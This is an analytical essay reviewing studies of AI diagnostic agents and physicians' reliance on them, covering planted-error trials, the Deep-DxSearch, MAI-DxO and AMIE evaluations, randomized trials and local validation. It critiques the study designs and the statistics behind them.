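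These averages understate the effect of flawed recommendations, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound ones. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14.4-point gap in first-choice accuracy came entirely from the other half, where it must have been about 29 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also voluntary, and physicians who never opened a flawed recommendation could not have been misled by it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

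Trained physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to wrong advice, but there was no group without the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group that received the diagnosis without supporting text, so the effect of the visible reasoning remains unknown.

Clinical experience seems to give partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

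### Three ways to present a diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested visible reasoning directly by comparing written explanations with a bare answer in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors uncorrected, so the wrong advice was the kind a language model really gives.

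A range in this table means that the figure differed between cases with a correct explanation and cases with an incorrect one. The last row is GPT-4's error rate times the share of wrong diagnoses that the radiologists accepted. For the list, "right" and "wrong" refer to its first entry.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
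| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |
| Accepted errors, share of all cases | 6–8% | 22–28% | 6% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists accepted about three in ten wrong diagnoses whether they saw the full reasoning or hardly any.

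The advantage over the single diagnosis seems to come from the cases GPT-4 got right. It got slightly more cases right when it wrote out its reasoning (16 instead of 15), and the radiologists accepted its correct answers more readily, which is a benefit because it reduces under-reliance.

The radiologists also seem not to have examined the reasoning very closely. GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis through a flawed explanation, and the radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% of correct diagnoses with a correct explanation. The cases differed, so the small increase means little, but careful checking would more likely have produced a visible drop in acceptance when the explanation was flawed.

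Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways to remove the effect of GPT-4's varying accuracy. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the single diagnosis (*P* = 0.016). They also compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. With accuracy that high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of these cases, so they show little about how radiologists respond to its errors.

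All the evidence on wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning comes from 23 radiologists assessing four cases. One unusually convincing mistake among the four could change the 30.4% figure considerably.

The result for the list is relevant to Deep-DxSearch, which also gives up to five diagnoses. The radiologists accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the list, even though a list should remind doctors of alternatives and GPT-4 put the right diagnosis second in three of the 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop thinking of diseases that are not on the list. The errors themselves may also have been more convincing, since the top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list but only four with the step-by-step version.

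### Learning from patients who contradict the advice

Doctors who use a system every day might discover its errors from their patients' outcomes, even if they miss those errors in its reasoning. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. The task concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and the physicians saw no explanations.

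Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Recovery did not depend on the labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

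| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works (105 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients who received it | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Effectiveness, as judged by the physicians (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug does nothing (118 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients who received it | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Effectiveness, as judged by the physicians (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

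The physicians followed the labels and afterwards believed that the drug worked better in the patients with the favourable label. In the first experiment, neither their attitude towards AI nor how reliable they thought this system was detectably affected how often they gave the drug, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified the physicians most at risk of being misled.

Following a label also reduces the chance of finding out that it is wrong. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and left only seven untreated. About five of those seven would have recovered, which suggests that the drug is useless, but seven patients are easy to overlook. There was much better evidence among the patients with the unfavourable label, because the average physician left about 19 of them untreated and about 13 of those recovered.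 The physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness in this group at 47 out of 100 on average.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the system was experimental, and normally work with protocols that they are right to follow. They might do better with a familiar disease. But they also learned the outcome for every patient within seconds, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis in an emergency department may never learn what happened to the patient. Doctors could therefore learn less from ordinary experience with a diagnostic agent than the physicians could from this experiment.

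### The Deep-DxSearch assistance study

Zheng and colleagues added their study with three physicians to support the claim that Deep-DxSearch helps doctors. The physicians, who had six, eight and more than ten years of experience, diagnosed 150 cases without AI, with DeepSeek-R1 and with Deep-DxSearch. Fifty cases involved common diseases, 50 involved rare ones, and 50 came from Xinhua Hospital.

| | Without AI | DeepSeek-R1 | Deep-DxSearch |
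|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 150 cases | 45.6% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy, 50 Xinhua cases | 44.0% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Transparency of the reasoning (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Clinical utility (1–5) | – | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Time efficiency (1–5) | – | 4.0 | 2.0 |

An improvement of 23.5 points is large, and it was almost the same at the unfamiliar hospital. The Xinhua result is striking for another reason. Working alone on the full set of Xinhua patients, the agent ranked the right disease first in 46.3% of cases, so the physicians with its help did much better than either the agent or the physicians alone. If the agent and the physicians made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right in

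$$1 - (1-0.440)(1-0.463) \approx 70\%$$

of cases. To reach 67.3% by choosing between their own diagnosis and the agent's first one, the physicians would have had to choose almost perfectly. More probably they also found right answers further down the agent's list, or in the records it had retrieved. It is also possible that these 50 cases, which a clinician had selected, were easier for the agent than the average Xinhua case.

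Zheng and colleagues report the physicians' average accuracy but don't separate the cases in which the agent was right from those in which it was wrong. The accepted errors therefore remain unknown. Suppose that the agent was right in 70% of the 150 cases and that the physicians were right 45.6% of the time when they rejected its advice. Both of the following would then produce an accuracy of 69.1%:

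| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted errors, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 90% | 79% | 24% |

The physicians in the top row are a good safeguard against the agent's errors, while those in the bottom row offer almost no protection. Zheng and colleagues could tell which row is closer to the truth by comparing each physician's answer with the agent's, using data they must already have.

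Each physician apparently saw the same patient three times. Zheng and colleagues randomized the order of the two assistants to reduce carry-over, the effect of remembering an earlier reading. Randomization spreads this effect evenly between the assistants but does not remove it. A physician who had first seen the case with Deep-DxSearch could still remember its answer when reading DeepSeek-R1's, which would make the two assistants look more alike than they are. If the unaided reading always came first, the physicians had also spent more time on each case before answering with AI, and part of the 23.5 points would come from practice. Zheng and colleagues don't mention a washout period, an interval of several weeks that lets readers forget the cases.

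Three physicians reading 150 cases produce 450 diagnoses, but these are not 450 independent pieces of evidence about doctors in general. To estimate how much other physicians would gain, one has to consider how far the gains of these three differed. With three people, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is

$$\text{average gain} \pm 4.30 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} \approx \text{average gain} \pm 2.5\,s$$

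where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual gains and 4.30 is the value of the *t* distribution for so small a sample. The improvement over no AI would be distinguishable from zero if *s* was below about 9.5 points, which is quite possible. For the 8.2-point lead over DeepSeek-R1, *s* would have to be below 3.3 points. So the study gives reasonable support to the claim that some physicians diagnose these cases better with the agent, and weak support to the claim that it helps more than DeepSeek-R1.

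Zheng and colleagues describe Deep-DxSearch as a "glass box" that lets clinicians verify the evidence before they accept a conclusion. But we can't tell from the physicians' accuracy whether seeing the evidence helped, because the two assistants also gave different diagnoses. Deep-DxSearch was right more often than DeepSeek-R1 in the accuracy tests, which would have helped even a physician who ignored the reasoning. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a study would have to show one group of physicians Deep-DxSearch's answers with the trace and another group the same answers without it.

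The rating scales also have problems. Physicians gave a high score for "diagnostic confidence" if they trusted the output and were willing to use it as the primary basis for the diagnosis, and a low score if they rejected it or had to cross-check it rigorously. A system that encouraged automation bias would score well on this scale. The time efficiency scale rated how fast the system responded, with a low score for more than 30 seconds and a high score for less than 20. Zheng and colleagues attribute the agent's time efficiency score of 2.0 to the time physicians needed to review its evidence, which the printed scale does not measure. Nobody seems to have reported how long the physicians spent on that evidence, which would help show whether they checked it.

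### Can a better presentation reduce accepted errors?

Explanations may still help clinicians catch errors, since most of the explanations tested in the experiments gave them little they could check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation that makes checking easier might therefore work where a longer argument does not. For the man with chest pain, "the overall picture suggests a cardiac cause" gives the doctor nothing to look up. If the explanation instead says "troponin high, sample taken at 14:10", the doctor can confirm it in the laboratory record within seconds and may notice another patient's name on the result.

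Links to sources alone probably won't be enough, since few of DeepRare's wrong diagnoses came from misused evidence. Showing which expected findings are missing from the patient's record might be more useful. In Deep-DxSearch's lupus case, a line such as "typical rash: not recorded" would have given the doctor a specific reason to doubt the agent's first choice, dermatomyositis, and something to examine. None of the experiments above tested this kind of explanation.

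Another proposal is to withhold the advice until the clinician has made a diagnosis. In *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), an interview study with physicians who had tried an AI decision-support system, a large proportion wanted to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), clinicians first judged an X-ray for a collapsed lung without AI, then saw the AI's markings and said whether these had changed their decision to order a CT scan.

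But doctors who have already made up their minds may ignore good advice too. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial with general practitioners in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had minimal benefit. ConfiDx also hardly improved the accuracy of the experts, who saw its output only after giving their own diagnosis. Late advice may thus reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Early advice risks over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient, and reported signs of this.

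The most encouraging result comes from warning physicians about AI advice rather than explaining the reasoning behind it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of the cases that advice contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians' reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other physicians' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

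This score covers all six cases, so it does not directly measure how many errors doctors accepted. But a warning should help mainly when the advice is wrong, so the gain most likely came from doctors accepting fewer errors. Whether the traffic light would work as well in a hospital depends on how well it detects errors that language models make naturally. Other models may easily recognize an error that somebody planted in a model's answer, because they would not have made it themselves. But models trained on similar text may make the same natural errors, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

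## How do AI diagnoses fare with real patients?

Experiments with planted errors show how clinicians respond to bad advice, but the participants mostly worked from prepared written cases. Real patients forget symptoms, leave out medicines and often recover before anyone finds out what they had. Microsoft came somewhat closer to these conditions by simulating whole investigations from case files. Researchers in Boston gave a model the notes of real emergency patients, and Google had an agent question patients before their appointments.

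### Simulated investigations

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) makes a language model play several doctors who debate a case, ask questions and order tests. It starts from a short description of the patient, and another AI agent answers its requests from the case file. In 2025 Microsoft reported that the system solved 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, pointed out that bold claims were based on research that had not been peer reviewed. The physicians also could not use the internet, an unusual restriction, according to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*.

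In October 2026 *Science* published a peer-reviewed study of the system, in which the physicians could consult reference material. It added 325 cases from an emergency department database. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) gives these results:

| | Journal cases (304) | Emergency cases (325) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 36.1% | 46.8% |
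| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |

The reference material probably explains part of the physicians' rise from 20% to 36.1%, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The physicians were still generalists working alone on cases that normally go to specialists or teams.

Microsoft also ran the language models without the orchestrator. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Inc. Russia report the figures:

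| Model and cases | Alone | With the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | nearly 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

GPT-5 alone was almost 43 points ahead of the physicians, and the orchestrator added about four. The debate between virtual doctors is the part of MAI-DxO that most resembles a reasoning trace, yet GPT-5.5 diagnosed the emergency cases just as well without it. The debate may have corrected some diagnoses and made an equal number wrong, which would leave the average unchanged. But these figures give clinicians no reason to think that a thorough debate about an emergency patient improved the diagnosis.

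Faulty reference diagnoses could also explain why the orchestrator made no difference there. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unchecked records have errors at the same rate, a system that diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 82 to 86%, depending on how many of the checked records are in the test set. GPT-5.5's score would then already be near the achievable maximum. But the clinicians may have picked doubtful records to check, in which case the maximum is higher.

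The emergency cases also exclude the patients who would reveal the most about dangerous mistakes. Every patient included had an identifiable complaint, a final diagnosis and a hospital admission. If a doctor had mistaken our smoker's heart attack for indigestion and sent him home, his record would not be in the collection. Also, when a file lacks an answer, the agent that simulates the patient's record may generate one, so MAI-DxO can receive a result that nobody measured, as DiagAgent did in its simulated hospital.

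At standardized US prices, MAI-DxO's tests cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests. With GPT-5, MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of a journal case from $8,400 to about $5,400, which may be more useful than the four-point gain in accuracy. The simulation did not assess whether the resulting treatment would have been safe.

### Notes from an emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, includes an experiment with real records. ChatAI's *AI Diagnoses Patients More Accurately Than Doctors in Emergency Room Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model and two physicians each reviewed the records of 76 emergency patients at several stages of their care. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* reports that the model received only the information available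 at each stage, which the researchers had not tidied.

At triage, the first assessment on arrival, OpenAI's o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases. The two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) did so in 55% and 50%. The evaluators did not know which answers came from the model, according to Hoodline's *Boston's new AI hotshot out-triages ER docs, study finds* (2026). The model was exact or very close for about nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. That is a respectable result for a model released in 2024, but two physicians cannot represent emergency doctors in general.

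The model worked only from notes written by staff, who had already decided what to ask, examine and record. An experienced nurse who suspects a heart attack will write down "pressing pain, spreading to the left arm" and may leave out that the patient ate a large meal. Staff have then done part of the diagnostic work before the model reads the note. The comparison with the two physicians is fair because they read the same notes, but emergency doctors rarely have to diagnose a patient they cannot see or question.

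In one example from Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained the illness, because lupus can inflame the heart. Finding such a clue in a long record is useful, since a busy doctor can easily miss it. But somebody had already recorded the information that pointed to lupus, and the example doesn't show whether the model's questions would have uncovered it if nobody had.

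No patient was treated on the model's advice, so the experiment did not show whether that advice would cause harm. A score for the diagnosis would also miss harmful recommendations. Peter Brodeur, one of the study's first authors, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk.

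### A hundred patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur also helped lead a study in which Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talked to patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October. Google funded the study and employs many of its authors.

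The patients had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. The agent kept a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of missing information, and used these to choose its next question. At the end it presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary beforehand. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that, because the replies had become too slow.

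Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those kept their appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), among its first three answers in 73 (75%), and among its first seven in 88 (90%), counting very close answers as correct. This is good for an agent that could neither examine the patients nor read their records, but a clinician who read only its first answer would have had the wrong diagnosis for 43 patients.

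However, the reference diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which usually came from the clinician at the appointment. The study team had sent that clinician AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses, so if the clinician adopted a wrong suggestion, the study could have counted AMIE as right. AMIE did somewhat better in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, which is consistent with this bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may also have arisen because illnesses that need no test are easier to diagnose.

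A panel of physicians then compared AMIE's work with the clinicians', three of them for each patient, without knowing whose was whose. These are the median verdicts for the 98 patients:

| | Clinician better | Equal | AMIE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

In separate ratings, the panel found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who might have used its help. It had no group of patients who hadn't talked to AMIE, so it can't show whether that help improved the clinicians' diagnoses. Clinicians who had read the transcript or summary reported in 25 of 44 surveys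 that it had definitely or probably changed what they did, but the study didn't measure whether those changes were improvements.

### What "no safety stops" means

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the conversation if AMIE's behaviour could cause clinical harm or if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed, or asked to end it. No supervisor had to stop a conversation. According to the preprint, supervisors spoke to the patient three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the *Lancet* version, mentions one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases.

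Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, using AMIE for all 1,452 urgent appointments the clinic scheduled during the study would have led to more than 40 stopped conversations. A live supervisor also sees only harm that is visible in the conversation. If AMIE reassured a patient with early cancer, the conversation might look safe.

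The patients were at lower risk than average because the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. None of the participants turned out to need emergency care, so the study could not test how AMIE handles a patient like the man with chest pain, who should call an ambulance. A test of another Google system gives some reason for concern. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that experienced physicians were better than the "AI co-clinician" at recognizing critical warning signs in a simulation with doctors playing the patients.

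A medically reasonable list of diagnoses can also do harm. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician rated the conversation with AMIE as somewhat harmful because the list included lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the clinician feared this might have made the patient anxious.

### Confidence that rises either way

AMIE generated a reasoning trace and an updated differential diagnosis between its messages, with a probability for each disease. Brodeur and colleagues saved these and checked whether the probabilities gave any sign of a wrong diagnosis. They used two measures. One was AMIE's confidence, the probability it assigned to its first answer. The other was the entropy of the whole list:

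$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of disease *i*. If AMIE gave four diseases 25% each, the entropy would be 2 bits. If it gave one of them 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy would be about 0.85 bits. Low entropy means that the agent's stated probabilities express near certainty about the diagnosis.

The researchers then compared the 55 conversations in which AMIE's first diagnosis was correct with the other 43. In both groups, confidence rose and entropy fell as the conversation went on, and neither measure differed significantly between the groups. In the 55 correct conversations, the accuracy of the differential diagnosis was high from the first exchange and still improved. In the other 43, accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start, even though AMIE's confidence had risen.

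Brodeur and colleagues compare this with premature closure, which was also common among Deep-DxSearch's failures on rare diseases. M3 Global Research describes another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues, in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early in uncertain cases. Easier cases may explain part of the pattern, though. If someone describes a typical bladder infection in the first message, AMIE will probably diagnose it correctly at once and keep that diagnosis, without having reasoned any better than it did about a patient with vague fatigue.

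The researchers conclude that just giving physicians the reasoning traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. If the traces are worded with equal confidence in both groups, a physician gets no warning from them. The researchers also withheld the traces from the clinicians in the study, largely because the traces were too long to read before an appointment. Their length is a strong practical objection, because clinicians can't detect errors in traces they don't have time to read.

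The analysis supports a narrower conclusion, that a clinician should not take AMIE's stated confidence as a sign that it is right. It gives much weaker support to the claim about traces, for several reasons:

- No clinician saw a trace, so the study did not measure what clinicians would have done with one.
- The researchers analysed the probabilities, but a trace also contains statements about the patient. A physician who reads "no regular medication" and knows that the patient takes a blood thinner can catch an error, however confident the agent is.
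- In 33 of the 43 unsuccessful conversations, the correct disease was on AMIE's list but not in first place. The analysis therefore mostly compares correct first answers with correct answers further down, and only ten cases show how AMIE reasons when it misses the disease altogether.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the accuracy at each step and knew the final diagnosis while doing so. It may have been generous to answers from a closely related model.

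The sample was also too small to rule out a useful signal. With groups of 55 and 43, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations if

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{55}+\tfrac{1}{43}} \approx 0.57$$

For normally distributed values, a difference of this size corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. AMIE's confidence could therefore have separated right from wrong first answers moderately well, and the study might easily have missed it. Brodeur and colleagues rightly present the analysis as exploratory.

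### Randomised trials

None of these studies shows whether doctors diagnose better because they have the software. For that, researchers need to assign doctors or patients at random to work with it or without it. The ALLIANCE trial, whose preprint appeared in 2026, did this with 82 physicians from seven hospitals in two countries. They diagnosed complex cases in rheumatology, the specialty for diseases of the joints and connective tissue. One group could use Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system based on a language model, and the other used conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the results:

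| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after using it | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Physicians using ordinary search tools improved as much as those using the AI, so the 11-point rise doesn't show that the AI itself helped. Either kind of tool may help, or a second look at the case may be enough. The same explanations could account for some of the 23.5-point gain in the Deep-DxSearch assistance study, which included no comparison with ordinary search.

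The time saved is a benefit if the physicians using the AI worked as carefully as the others. Accuracy was practically the same in both groups, so the figures don't show that the AI made diagnoses worse. But Yesil Science warns of rapid, highly confident errors, and the trial's researchers reported over-reliance and persistent overconfidence. As with Deep-DxSearch, average accuracy can't show how many of the AI's errors the physicians accepted.

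These results concern the physicians' answers and speed, not what happened to patients. An earlier trial, DDX-BRO (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), came closer to patient care by comparing diagnoses made with and without a computerised support system in emergency patients. It used a cluster-randomised crossover design, in which whole groups, rather than individual patients, switch between the two conditions in a random order. Brodeur and colleagues cite it with other research on older programs that list possible diseases, and say these programs have had limited impact on patient care. The older programs were much less capable than current language models, so a new trial could turn out differently, but their record shows that a good list of diseases does not automatically lead to better care.

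### Rare failures and unusual patients

With 98 patients, the AMIE study was far too small to rule out a fatal mistake that happens once in a thousand patients, which takes about 3,000 cases. A trial that tries to show an improvement also needs a large number of patients. Suppose doctors miss a serious disease in 2% of patients and an agent reduces this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs

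$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.99}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

patients. Somebody would also have to follow them for long enough to discover the diseases that both the doctor and the agent had missed.

The studies also cover very different patients, and good results with one group may not carry over to another. The journal cases used to test MAI-DxO are nearly all unusual, and they include no healthy people. An agent that does well on them could still diagnose rare diseases too often in ordinary patients. For example, an agent might name a disease in 90% of the patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. If the disease affects one patient in a thousand, the agent would name it correctly in 9 out of 10,000 patients and wrongly in about 200. Only about 4% of those diagnoses would be right, and the patients wrongly diagnosed might have unnecessary tests.

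AMIE had the opposite mix of patients. They had common complaints, were already patients of the clinic, had English listed as their main language and owned a computer. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Older patients tend to have more diseases and take more medicines. AMIE's supervisors noticed that this made the conversations longer, and it may also make diagnosis harder.

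Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess, a large academic hospital in Boston, led both the emergency-record study and the AMIE study. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO there too, with real patients instead of simulated ones. Consenting patients will interact with the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. All three projects involve the same hospital, and a rural clinic where nobody can order a same-day scan would pose different problems.

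### Did sound reasoning produce the good results?

An agent can do well in any of these studies by using information that its trace doesn't mention. This was easiest in the emergency department, where the notes may have included the staff's suspicions about the diagnosis. The researchers could test for this by deleting every remark about a suspected disease, keeping the symptoms and measurements, and running the model again. If its triage score fell from 67% to 50%, much of its advantage there would have come from the staff's judgement. The two physicians would also need to read the edited notes, because they may have relied on the same remarks.

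AMIE had less opportunity to repeat someone else's diagnosis, because it had no medical record and took the history itself. Patients could still have told it what an earlier doctor suspected or what they had read online. Brodeur and colleagues have the transcripts and could run a perturbation test by changing one answer, such as whether the pain gets worse with exertion, and letting AMIE continue from there.

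## Under what conditions can a clinician rely on a preliminary AI diagnosis?

A doctor who reads an agent's diagnosis usually can't tell whether the written reasoning produced it. How much this matters depends on what justifies relying on a diagnosis, and people who write about medical AI disagree about that.

### Tested performance or reasons a doctor can check

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a diagnostic system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains unclear. They can justify using these drugs because there is evidence that the drugs help. London argued that diagnostic systems should meet the same standard, so developers should show how well a system performs for a particular purpose. In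 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued that current methods of explaining AI can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation protects patients better.

The experiments on over-reliance give this position some support, because visible reasoning did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. But the comparison with drugs is limited, because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while an agent's accuracy can change with the patients, the style of the notes or an update to the model. A doctor also can't tell from a validated accuracy of 80% which of the agent's diagnoses are wrong.

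Others hold that a clinician responsible for a patient must be able to check the basis of each recommendation. The best argument for this is that the clinician often knows something the agent doesn't. If a patient's high troponin result came from somebody else's blood, even an agent with an excellent record would misdiagnose the patient, and the clinician has a reason to look at the laboratory slip only if she knows that the diagnosis depends on troponin. It also seems unfair to hold her responsible for a recommendation she couldn't question.

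Doctors already rely on many things they can't check. A doctor who reads a troponin level trusts the laboratory's quality control instead of inspecting the analyser herself. An AI's reasoning trace also lets her check only what it mentions, and it may omit the referral letter that determined the diagnosis.

Individual checks can even do harm if the agent is very accurate. Suppose that by checking, a doctor rejects 30% of the wrong diagnoses but also 10% of the right ones:

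| Agent's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses rejected, per 100 patients | Right diagnoses rejected, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 12 | 6 |

With the 95% agent, the doctor discards about six correct diagnoses for every error she catches. Checking may still be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous and a rejection only leads to another blood test. With the 60% agent, checking is much easier to justify. So a clinician needs validation partly to know how much checking is worth doing. The conditions below draw on both positions, since neither replaces the other.

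### Validation on local patients

Suppose a system detects a disease with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the patients who have it) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who don't). Of the patients it assesses, 20% have the disease in a referral hospital and 2% in a general practice.

| Per 1,000 patients | Referral hospital | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
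| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180/260 ≈ 69% | 18/116 ≈ 16% |

The system works equally well in both places by its own measures, but the general practitioner should expect five of every six flags to be wrong. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

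The fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both places. In the hospital, the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. In the practice, they go from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of 16%.

Sensitivity and specificity change too. Patients in a referral hospital often have more advanced disease, which is easier to recognize. If sensitivity fell to 70% in the practice, only 12.5% of flags would be right. But a practice also sees many people who are healthy or have a minor illness, and they may be easier to clear than hospital patients with a similar disease. A specificity of 95% would raise the share to 27%. Referred patients also arrive with earlier test results and a letter describing another doctor's suspicion. A system can use this information, but a general practitioner can't yet provide it.

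The net effect has to be measured, because the hospital's figures aren't enough to work it out. A practice could run the agent on consecutive patients, hide its diagnoses from the doctors, and compare them with the final diagnoses. The patients need to be consecutive because selecting interesting cases would reproduce the hospital's mix of patients.

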